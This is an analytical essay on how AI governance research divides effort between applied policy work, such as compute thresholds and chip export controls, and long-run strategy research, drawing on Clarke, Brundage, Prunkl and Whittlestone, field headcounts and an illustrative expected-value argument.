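# Applied policy and long-run strategy in AI governance research: how to divide the effort

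## What counts as applied policy work and what counts as long-run strategy

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers, political scientists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists work on it in universities, think tanks, governments and AI companies. Its questions range from who should pay when a driverless car injures someone to whether rival states could agree to limit the most powerful AI systems. The field also covers decision-makers outside government. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a review of grants by the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser counts norms, processes and politics as part of governance, as well as laws.

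Some researchers work on policies that someone is about to decide, such as the wording of a bill or a company's rules for releasing a model. Others work on questions that no decision-maker is waiting on, such as which outcomes governance should aim for and what advanced AI will make possible. Most of the debate about how to divide effort between the two has taken place in a small community worried about extreme risks from AI, up to human extinction. Many of its members call themselves longtermists, meaning that they give great weight to effects on the far future. People in this community also had a stake in the answer. Muehlhauser helped decide which projects Open Philanthropy funded. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) argued for investment in the field while he led the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research group that Open Philanthropy funded.

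### Clarke's spectrum, from goals to implementation

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022), written from inside that community, describes a spectrum of work with five stages, ordered from furthest from practice to closest. Strategy researchers look for high-level goals worth pursuing, and tactics researchers look for plans to achieve them. Policy developers turn a plan into a recommendation that is ready for a policymaker. Advocates push for its adoption, and civil servants or company staff implement it. Limits on computing power ("compute") are a good test case because people have worked on them at every stage.

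At the strategy stage, researchers ask whether such limits are desirable at all. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is an unusually good means of controlling AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, a few firms dominate key steps in making them, and a developer training a large model needs thousands of them in a data centre that uses a lot of power. These facts don't settle how that control should be used. Muehlhauser was unsure whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, since it might shift the advantage to states with lower safety standards. The same doubt applies to a compute limit, and resolving it is strategy research.

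Strategy research can be narrow. Clarke distinguishes targeted work, in which the researcher knows what larger question the answer will serve, from exploratory work, in which the researcher only expects it to be useful. Someone who estimates how much computation a human brain performs, to guess when AI might match it, is answering a narrow question for a strategic purpose. Clarke even counts the mapping of the semiconductor supply chain by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as strategy, although it is a data exercise and CSET, a Washington think tank, otherwise works mostly at the later stages.

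If a limit looks desirable, the tactical problem is to find an arrangement that would hold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set strict caps above which nobody may train a model, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs), a thousandfold spread. Two of these four also cap the speed of a computing cluster in operations per second, which limits how quickly its owner could reach the training cap. The other four proposals leave the number open and concentrate on verification. Sastry and colleagues list other tools: an international register of AI chips, compulsory reporting by cloud providers, physical limits on the connections between chips, and controls that let a risky training run start only when several parties consent. They judge that some compute-based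 policies were already in pilot use and that others still needed basic research, so tactical work can be as exploratory as strategy.

Policy development begins when someone has to choose a specific number and write it into law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations and that the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. Developers may train models above either threshold, but the AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on the developer. According to the California report, thresholds are hard to draft because most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides companies sharply into those inside and those outside, and because regulators can seldom measure the property that worries them. Drafters must also decide who may change the number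 later. The AI Act lets the European Commission do so by delegated act, without full approval from the Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this provision as an example to follow because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

Details of this kind can decide whether a rule works. Clarke gives the example of a subtle loophole that makes a regulation useless, and compute thresholds may have one. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing regime counts the computation used to train a model, but none attaches a duty to inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it.

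Advocates work out who should make a request, to whom, and when. They are active on every side of the question, and some have money at stake. Restricting who may buy AI chips also limits computing power. Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* how the chipmaker Nvidia, with White House backing, led the lobbying that removed one such restriction from the 2025 defence package. The measure would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before any were sold to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

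Officials and compliance staff implement policy and find out what its drafters missed. Although President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats it as proof that a government can administer compute reporting, but notes that nobody tested the reports against a company determined to cheat. No regime yet has an independent technical means of checking the figures that developers submit. The same paper estimates that training compute for frontier systems, the most advanced of their day, doubles about every six months. At that pace it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, and a fixed threshold soon covers far more models than its drafters had in mind.

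Findings like these send people back to earlier stages, as Clarke expected. If an official cannot check a number, for example, the tactics researcher has a new problem to solve. One commenter on Clarke's post doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation. Compute thresholds have since come close, though how much credit researchers deserve is a separate question. Clarke does not count recruiting and training new people as a stage, because this work supports every stage.

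*Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, divides the field differently from Clarke, into clarifying problems, identifying options and making proposals. Compute appears under all three headings. Studies of the chip supply chain help clarify the problem, on-chip performance caps and inspections are options, and schemes for compute security are proposals. Clarke puts the choice of goals at the start, but the review puts it near the end, beside the concrete proposals, because its author reasons that people can set priorities only with some view of both the problem and the available levers. The review also groups research and advocacy for a proposal together, while Clarke separates them. The review is the better index to the literature, but Clarke's ordering is more useful for dividing effort because it shows how far each piece of work is from a decision.

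### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

People often describe the same division as one between near-term and long-term work, although Clarke's stages do not depend on dates. Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses these terms in more than one sense. It defines short-term policy by date, as work on "issues society is grappling with today", such as algorithmic bias. It defines long-term policy by the state of the technology, as work on issues that arise only, or much more strongly, once AI is far more advanced. It also puts strategic questions, such as whether access to AI should be narrow or wide, under the long-term heading. Brundage conceded that the distinction was not very solid, because the supposedly long-term issues might arrive early.

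Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, split the distinction between near-term and long-term into four dimensions. *Capabilities* is whether research focuses on the challenges of current AI systems or those of "much more advanced AI systems". *Impacts* is whether it focuses on immediate effects on society or possible effects much further into the future. *Certainty* is whether it focuses on issues that are "relatively certain and well-understood" or on more uncertain and speculative ones. *Extremity* is whether it considers impacts at all scales or prioritizes those that may be particularly large.

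All four are matters of degree, and they are not independent, since a person who looks for the largest impacts will usually have to accept speculative ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone read the first pair as time horizons and the second pair as motives: certainty and extremity tend to explain why a researcher picked a subject. Their most useful observation is that capabilities and impacts can come apart. An unjust scoring system in use today might entrench inequality for generations, and present-day data collection might permanently change what people expect of privacy. Both are distant impacts of current technology, and a field that sorts itself into two camps is likely to overlook them. (Prunkl and Whittlestone put their own work in roughly this region and called it neglected, so they were also making a case for what they do.)

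The confusion has also produced arguments that don't address the view they are meant to rebut. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In 2016 he answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with survey evidence that experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never relied on such systems being imminent. Etzioni had disputed when they would arrive, but the real disagreement was over whether anyone could usefully work on the problem in advance.

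All four dimensions describe the concern behind a piece of research. Clarke's spectrum describes how close the research is to a decision, which can vary separately from the concern. In conference slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Dafoe defined policy as the translation of long-term goals into "concrete near-term policy actions", so that work on an immediate choice starts from a distant concern. Muehlhauser took the same view as a funder. He expected much of Open Philanthropy's money to go to immediate, tractable issues, provided that the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome of transformative AI. He defined transformative AI as AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

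Together, the two questions give four kinds of work, and there are real examples of each. Prunkl and Whittlestone place the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, among those who study the immediate effects of current systems, and its 2018 report made recommendations to regulators on issues such as facial recognition. They also cite, as near-term work, a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who surveyed the public on how a self-driving car should weigh its passengers' lives against those of pedestrians. The technology was already on the roads, but the study explored a dilemma rather than informing a particular pending rule. Among work on more distant concerns, the California report advised on which developers a frontier AI law should cover, partly because of the severe harms that increasingly capable models might cause. Clarke's leading example of strategy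 research is the "biological anchors" forecast, which uses the computation in biological brains to estimate when transformative AI might arrive.

| | Near concern | Distant concern |
|---|---|---|
| **Applied work** | AI Now Institute's 2018 report: recommendations on facial recognition and other systems in use | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*: which developers a frontier AI law should cover |
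| **Foundational work** | Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's 2016 study: public views on whom a self-driving car should protect | The biological anchors forecast: when transformative AI might arrive |

The table reduces the four dimensions to a single contrast between near and distant concerns. The California report falls close to the middle, since frontier models already exist. The table does distinguish two moves a researcher can make. A researcher who gives up forecasting to draft threshold rules moves from the bottom row to the top and may keep the same concern. Leaving facial recognition for superintelligence means changing concerns, and the case for that depends on beliefs about the pace of AI and on moral commitments, such as whether people alive today, or those worst off, have a special claim. The dispute over strategy and applied policy is mostly about the move between rows, and most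 participants already have distant concerns.

### Three hard cases

Developing a technical standard for testing current AI models seems clearly applied when judged by how close the work is to a decision. The European standards organisations are responsible for writing standards to support the AI Act, and a researcher who proposes a test procedure to them is addressing a body that must accept or reject a text.

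The concern behind it is harder to classify, because such a procedure might serve both people who want fewer faulty medical devices and people who hope that testing habits formed now will carry over to far more powerful systems. Muehlhauser listed better methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI among the few goals he had come to favour for long-run reasons. Standards can also outlast the technology they were written for. *Advanced AI Governance* uses the term "para-regulation" for the way standards bodies shape later law by establishing basic concepts and terms, without imposing substantive rules. A committee that settles what "systemic risk" means for today's models may also settle it for their successors. That possibility places the standard among the distant impacts of current technology, but the work is still applied. The research becomes strategy when the researcher asks whether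 more testing is a goal worth having, or whether passing a laboratory test gives companies false comfort.

An export control on chips is hard to classify by the concern behind it, because supporters of the same clause may want it for incompatible reasons. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would require a licence to export chips above one threshold of power and ban sales to countries of concern above a higher one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, and its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, defended it as a matter of "the future of military warfare". Someone who fears an uncontrolled race towards superintelligence could support the same bill to slow the race, or oppose it on the ground that it gives China a reason to build its own supply chain and removes a future point of leverage.

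The research behind such a control is easier to classify than the control itself. Eastland reports that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence legislation, which had yet to pass. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. Research on whether chips can reliably report their location is applied, because it addresses a factual question that bears directly on a vote.

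The people who know most about whether chip tracking is feasible also have a commercial interest in the answer. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a report on the dispute by MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's own staff had told him in technical discussions that they could track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's questions. An independent engineer can add something here that neither a lobbyist nor a strategist can.

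The bill's wording also raises applied questions. The committee's text allows "periodic" audits of the places where the chips are supposed to be, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that an audit on a predictable date gives a smuggler time to move the goods. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is common in arms inspection and shows that one adjective can greatly affect how well a bill works. Rehman also urges American readers to press the Commerce Department to act faster than the bill's deadlines require, so the post combines policy analysis and advocacy within a few paragraphs.

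Enforcing export controls also raises applied questions. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from illegal exporters. An economist could estimate whether such rewards would bring witnesses forward. Whether keeping advanced chips out of China makes a catastrophe less likely is a strategy question, though researchers working on either question would probably describe their subject as export controls.

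The definitions are most likely to fail on scenario forecasts. Such a forecast might be a detailed narrative of the next five years of AI, with dates and named institutions, written to alarm officials. Its estimates are strategy research of the sort Clarke puts first, since the expected date and speed of progress affect which goals make sense. Choosing to present them as a story, and choosing who should read it, is persuasion. *Advanced AI Governance* lists spreading narratives among the ways to influence governments and gives two precedents: the novel *Ghost Fleet*, which shaped Pentagon views of emerging technology, and the television film *The Day After*, which helped motivate nuclear arms control.

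The scenario is written for officials, but it counts as applied work only if it helps them with a choice they actually face. An official who finishes it alarmed, with no clearer view of how to vote on chip tracking, has read a mix of strategy research and advocacy. These parts are best judged separately, the forecast on its evidence and reasoning, whatever its effect on readers, and the persuasion on what readers go on to do. A useful check is whether the authors would still have published if their estimates had been undramatic. If they would have looked for another scenario instead, advocacy was guiding the work rather than research.

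### Working definitions

*Applied policy research* is meant to inform a decision that a government, company or standards body faces now or soon. *Strategy research* asks which high-level goals AI governance should pursue and which developments matter most for them. *Macrostrategy* is its broadest form, the study of how the arrival of advanced AI could unfold and which problems deserve priority. Applied and strategy research are defined by what they are meant to inform, and either can start from a near or a distant concern. Tactics research lies between them and counts as applied once an identifiable body faces the choice, so a verification plan for a treaty that no state is negotiating does not yet count.

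Strategy researchers hope to supply *strategic clarity*, a well-grounded view of which intermediate goals are worth pursuing and why. An *intermediate goal* is a nearer aim, such as better model testing, that people pursue because it should improve long-run outcomes. The *neglectedness* of a problem is how little effort it receives relative to its importance, which affects how much one more person can add. *AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or effect on the world, and *leverage* is how much a given effort would improve outcomes if a particular timeline is correct. *Career capital* is the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make a person's later work more effective.

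*Advocacy* is work to persuade decision-makers or the public to adopt a policy. It is a third activity, separate from applied research even when the same person does both. An engineer who shows that a chip-tracking scheme would fail has done applied research, whether or not anyone wanted to hear the result. A foundation that shifts money from forecasting to lobbying has not funded applied research by doing so. Brundage listed advocacy as a separate role in 2017 because he saw few good proposals to promote. He expected more value at that time from people who would develop proposals, but allowed that advocacy might eventually become critical.

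## How many people do each kind of work, and how the balance has moved

In 2017, Brundage saw few good proposals to promote, and hardly anyone was writing them. That June, Wiblin (2017) announced Brundage's guide in *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* and listed questions that AI policy experts should take up, though few decision-makers, if any, were waiting for the answers. The questions included who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether states would need a treaty to prevent an arms race.

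The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future, launched a Governance of AI Program the same year under Dafoe. The *FHI Final Report* includes a group photograph with nine people named, including Bostrom.

Carrick Flynn, one of the nine, tried to explain in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) why the field could not simply hire more people. He blamed tangled, poorly defined research questions and institutions too small to absorb newcomers. He wanted people who could do "disentanglement research", which meant working out the core concepts and questions of a field that had no settled methods. He thought even a little progress would open up work for many other researchers and for people who put policies into practice. Flynn was recommending the kind of work his own colleagues did, and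 his post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". It is still a good record of the order in which people then expected effort to move, with strategy first and applied work once the questions were clearer.

### Universities first, then think tanks

Much of the early growth took place in universities. Cambridge opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence followed in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute peaked at about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Its staff also worked on biosecurity, population ethics and other subjects, but the governance programme eventually became the largest team. In 2018 Oxford also opened the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good, with AI as one of many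 subjects.

Think tanks with closer ties to decision-makers opened in the same years. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese's survey of organisations, dates the AI Now Institute to 2017, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London to 2018 and CSET to 2019. By its own account, FHI also did more policy work in the years before the pandemic, and in 2021 it co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks. Its governance team left Oxford that year to escape what FHI called bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty, and became the separate Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

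### After ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many officials had to think about AI for the first time. According to Pluribus News' *How states responded to AI in 2023* (2023), US state policymakers had to understand the technology before they could regulate it, and by autumn 2023 dozens of lawmakers were studying it in a multi-state working group. The OECD (2023), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, updated its definition of an AI system that November to help countries write compatible laws. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) called the period "the most consequential year for AI governance yet".

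McAleese's table of organisations gives a rough idea of where the new effort went. It lists 45 organisations that work on AI safety without doing technical research, with a total staff of 489 full-time equivalents (FTE, where two half-time employees count as one). Twenty of the 45 started in 2023 or later, and their entries add up to 195 FTE. Of these, 111 work at organisations McAleese labels "governance", 46 at "advocacy" organisations and 32 at "research" organisations. Three government offices (the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office) account for 85 of the 111 governance FTE. The table leaves out groups that closed and doesn't record how older groups changed, so it is weak evidence about the balance in any one year. But it fits the view that most new posts after ChatGPT were close to policy decisions.

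GovAI, an older group that began inside a philosophy faculty, now does mostly applied work. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists company risk management, US policy and the design of regulation among its main workstreams. Its researchers forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2028, and one of them served as a vice-chair in drafting the code of practice that explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Both projects informed real decisions. The centre's spending almost doubled in a year, to $11.9 million in 2025. It also plans to study the effects of automating AI research, which is closer to strategy.

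Demand has not fallen since. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, US federal policy shifted towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. Someone had to settle the definitions and thresholds in each of those bills.

### Two closures and a new group of strategists

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In their closing statement, its members attribute the closure to the philosophy faculty, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, though this is one side's account of a long dispute. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, and its statement gives no reason.

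A large part of FHI's £13.3 million grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process hires and then stopped them altogether. The FHI case therefore doesn't suggest that the closures were a verdict on long-run research. The timing still affected the balance, because FHI lost lead researchers and most of its junior ones as policy demand was rising, while the governance team that had left Oxford kept growing.

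Strategy research has since regrouped, mostly outside universities. 80,000 Hours names Forethought, which studies the challenges of very rapid AI progress, as the clearest example of a group focused on AI macrostrategy. Its guide, *Macrostrategy research*, also lists the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, and a new AI strategy team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities that had not yet published anything. McAleese dates the AI Futures Project to 2024 but the Forethought Foundation to 2018, so not all of these groups are new. The guide also includes grantmakers, such as a Coefficient Giving team that works on special projects for short AI timelines. The groups are small and selective in hiring, and 80,000 Hours warns that readers may struggle to find a job in the field.

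Since 2017, the field has grown from a few people who mostly studied long-run questions to several hundred who mostly work on other questions. The direction of that change is fairly certain, but its size is not, because people counted different things when they measured the field.

### What each count covers

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, Clarke guessed in 2022 that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The estimate counts people by motive, so of two people drafting the same liability rule, it would include the one concerned about future generations and leave out the one concerned about today's harms.

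One commenter pointed out that very few people at CSET or The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, approached the work as longtermists. The commenter said the share was higher at DeepMind and OpenAI, though still a minority, and that most or all staff at FHI approached it that way. Clarke agreed. The organisations named in the post are therefore a poor guide to who the 60 were, and adding up their staff would give a much larger number.

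Clarke also regretted not having had time to estimate how much effort went into each kind of work. This would have been difficult because the post lists ten organisations where some people did strategy research and nine where some did tactics research, and eight are on both lists. Clarke would have had to ask individuals how they spent their time.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made a more careful count in 2025 for a different purpose, which was to compare the number of researchers with the number of advocates. He went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of organisations working on AI governance in the United States and sorted their staff by job title. "Researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" counted as research, while "government relations associate" and "communications director" counted as advocacy. He split managers and support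 staff between the two according to what their organisation did, and counted people as half-time if they seemed to work partly on other subjects. He counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

He left out government employees, professors without a link to a research or advocacy group, technical alignment researchers, and organisations that mainly recruit or raise funds. He also excluded people who would leave AI entirely to individual companies. He counted staff outside the United States only if their job titles showed an American focus, which ruled out large British groups such as GovAI.

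Researchers still outnumber advocates when his assumptions are changed. He omitted the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which forecasts trends in AI, and adding them as researchers would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 4.0. He also omitted his own ten staff, and adding them all as advocates instead would lower it to about 3.1. When he assumed that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a professional, the ratio was still nearly three to one.

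Outsiders cannot check the individual judgements, because Green-Lowe did not publish his list. Some organisations prefer not to be known for work on catastrophic risk, and he offered to show the names only to people who identified themselves and had a specific concern. He also had a stake in the result. He used the ratio to argue that the field should move people from research into advocacy. By his own account, most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his group, and he expected its staff to need new jobs soon.

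The broadest recent count is McAleese's 489 FTE, from September 2025. McAleese searched for organisations using an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed what fraction of each staff worked on AI safety. Excluding the three government offices, the organisations he labels governance, research or forecasting have about four FTE for every one at an advocacy body. This ratio seems to support Green-Lowe, though the comparison is loose because Green-Lowe sorted individual people rather than whole organisations. McAleese's labels also don't match the distinction between applied and strategy work well, since he lists both CSET and Forethought as "research" and the AI Futures Project as "advocacy".

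Readers disagreed about whether the total was too high or too low. One who worked at the Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed FTE were relevant to the governance of transformative AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure might be too high. Another thought undercounting was the larger problem, since many people do safety work at places that never call it that, including Chinese research institutes.

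80,000 Hours estimates in a guide that "probably only dozens of people" do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI. The guide gives no list or method for this estimate. It cites a forecasting model released in December 2025, so the estimate is no older than that. 80,000 Hours promotes careers it considers valuable, and the guide recommends this one, so the figure is worth checking, though that doesn't mean it is wrong.

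| Who counted | When | Figure | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | 2022 | About 60 people | Anyone in AI governance with a longtermist motive |
| Green-Lowe | 2025 | 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates | Staff working on the United States, outside government, by job title |
| McAleese | September 2025 | 489 FTE | Staff of 45 non-technical organisations worldwide, some of them government bodies |
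| 80,000 Hours | December 2025 or later | "Probably only dozens" | People doing dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI |

### Why the figures do not form a series

The table's rise from 60 people to 489 in three years reflects both growth in the field and a change in who was counted. McAleese found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, so some of the growth is real. But the first figure counts people by motive, while the second counts them by employer and includes 85 government staff who weren't asked about their motives.

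Estimates of GovAI's size depend heavily on the counting rules. According to its 2025 report, the centre grew from around 30 full-time staff at the start of that year to 40 at the end, including visitors and operations staff. Its research team grew from 11 to 17. For the same year, Green-Lowe credited GovAI with 32 research positions and McAleese with 40 FTE. GovAI also supported 15 one-year research scholars in 2025, and differences in how such visitors were counted could explain much of the gap.

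Even one person's counts may not be comparable over time. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese settled on five people at the Leverhulme Centre after readers questioned an earlier figure. Three years later, his table listed 25 at the same centre. A looser rule about whom to count would produce that increase even if the centre had hired no one. For his growth curves, McAleese also assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff, so the curves mostly show when organisations started.

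The term "AI governance" also covers a different occupation. Companies employ "AI governance professionals" to check that their use of AI complies with the law. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* (2025) covers that occupation, and almost half of its respondents ranked AI governance among their organisation's top five strategic priorities. A survey that included these professionals would describe a different population from any in the table.

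A more basic limit of Green-Lowe's ratio is that it doesn't separate applied work from strategy work. He counts as researchers both an engineer who tests whether chips can report their location and a philosopher who asks what a good future would look like. The ratio would be 3.6 to one whether nine-tenths of his 202.5 researchers did applied work or nine-tenths did strategy work.

He believed that most of the research was too abstract. He ranked work by how many steps separate it from changing the incentives of AI developers, with drafting a law at two steps, commenting on a proposal at three and general theory at four. He supported his belief with examples but didn't count how many researchers worked at each level. His levels also don't match the distinction between applied and strategy research. For example, an argument about where to set a compute threshold is three steps away on his scale,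 but it is clearly applied research if a legislature is choosing the number.

### Which work is more neglected

Headcounts measure only the effort side of neglectedness, but by that measure dedicated AI macrostrategy does seem very small. Six of the places that 80,000 Hours suggests for such work are also among McAleese's non-technical organisations: Forethought, the AI Futures Project, the Center on Long-Term Risk, Rethink Priorities, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Together they had 48 FTE in September 2025, and several of them mostly do other things. Redwood Research and ACS Research, which 80,000 Hours also suggests, are on his technical list and add 15 FTE. His tables leave out independent researchers and some groups that 80,000 Hours names, but "dozens" still looks about right. GovAI and CSET, which lean towards applied work, together had 60 FTE.

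The number of people doing strategy research as a whole is harder to estimate, because much of it takes place inside organisations like those two. These counts also omit many people who do applied work, such as legislative staff and company lawyers, but hardly anyone outside the field is paid to do macrostrategy.

More people work on applied policy, but some applied questions may still have no researcher working on them. Hundreds of researchers are spread across a record number of state bills, the AI Act and several export-control proposals, so a particular clause can end up being examined only by lobbyists. An extra person might therefore add more by studying that clause than by joining those who already write about the speed of AI progress. That depends on how much each kind of work improves decisions, which staff numbers don't measure.

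A better count would cover the same population in at least two different years and classify projects instead of employers. One person would record which decision each project was meant to inform, who faced that decision and when. A second person would independently classify a sample to check whether the categories can be applied consistently. Staff time and grant money would need to be classified the same way, with separate figures for government, company and university posts.

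Titles and abstracts would not be enough to tell which kind of work a paper is. In 2025, GovAI highlighted a comparison of the cost of building data centres in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. It might inform a pending decision about exports or permits, or it might just help people understand why companies are building in the Gulf. Only the researcher, or an official who used the result, could say which.

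## The case for putting more effort into long-run strategy

Few people do dedicated strategy research, but that alone doesn't show that more people should. The case for moving effort towards it starts from the risk of a costly mistake. People who work hard for the wrong policy can leave the world worse off, and researchers don't yet know well enough which policies are the wrong ones. Bostrom made the point briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and others who worry about extreme risks from AI have since filled it out. Taken together, their versions have five premises:

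1. Nobody knows with much confidence which intermediate goals would improve the long-run outcome.
2. Pursuing a wrong goal can do harm, and the harm may be hard to undo.
3. Research can reduce the uncertainty.
4. A good answer would direct the work of many people who come later.
5. Too few people are looking for one.

Most of those who made the argument had some stake in it. When Flynn wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, he was the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson (2019) wrote *A case for strategy research* partly to explain why Convergence, a new strategy research organisation, should exist, and they urged donors to fund more groups like it. Muehlhauser's diagnosis is harder to attribute to self-interest, because he had money to give away and admitted in *A personal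 take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good grants in AI governance.

### An example with numbers

Numbers make the reasoning easier to check, though these are only illustrative because nobody has measured them. Suppose researchers in a field have 100 units of effort and are inclined to support a policy that they think has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of backfiring. Each unit spent on the policy does 1 unit of good if it helps and 1 unit of harm if it backfires, so the expected value per unit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Spending all 100 units now therefore has an expected value of 20.

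The field could instead put 20 units into research first. If that raises its chance of backing a helpful policy from 60 to 75 per cent, each of the remaining 80 units is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and together they yield 40, double the original 20. To yield just the original 20, they would have to be worth 0.25 each, which takes a 62.5 per cent chance. The research therefore breaks even if it raises the chance by two and a half percentage points.

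Delay can cancel the gain. If waiting for the research to finish halves what the policy achieves, the 40 falls to 20, which is no better than acting at once.

Research improves the chance of success only if the researchers might recommend something other than the field's favourite policy. It can't turn a harmful policy into a helpful one, and a field that expects further study to confirm its favourite should already be more confident in it. Suppose exactly one of two opposed policies helps, and the researchers identify it three times in four. A field that follows their advice will succeed 75 per cent of the time.

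If the only alternative to the policy is to do nothing, the same research is worth less. The field then goes ahead when the policy is good and the researchers approve it (0.6 × 0.75, or 45 per cent of cases), and when it is bad and they approve it by mistake (0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent). The 80 units yield 80 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 28. This is still more than 20, but a delay that reduced the value by 30 per cent would remove the advantage. Strategists therefore have a stronger claim on the field's effort when they can propose an alternative than when they can only advise against a policy.

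### Uncertainty about the goals

Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted by Rozendal and colleagues, that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning that nobody could say whether more of something would make the outcome better or worse. Flynn gave examples in 2017. He didn't know whether intellectual-property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, or whether to want a national AI laboratory or strict liability for AI accidents. He had heard thoughtful people argue, at least plausibly, that antitrust law and openness might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be useful, though he stressed that they were exploring possibilities and didn't hold these views firmly.

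Muehlhauser, a funder, had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with experienced people in the field, and he reported "very little consensus" on which of them were even better than nothing. They didn't agree on whether slower AI progress would lower the risk. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had been in the field long enough to form a view.

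Open Philanthropy then paid for a survey on the question, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, the researchers asked 229 people who knew the field how they would feel about money going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and 107 replied. Respondents also described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results.

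The survey's results would be the best available test of the first premise, but Rethink Priorities gives a summary only to people who request it and expects them to follow a policy on sharing it. Outsiders can't see how much the 107 respondents agreed. The survey also closed around the time ChatGPT came out. Someone who worked on it later warned that readers might notice odd omissions, because so many policy opportunities had opened since.

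A survey with public results supports the opposite view. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey* (2023), polled 51 experts from universities, civil society and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They asked whether those companies should adopt each of 50 safety and governance practices. According to the full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), a majority favoured each practice but one, and average support was 85.2 per cent. Five practices each had 98 per cent support: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, restrictions on how customers use a model, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

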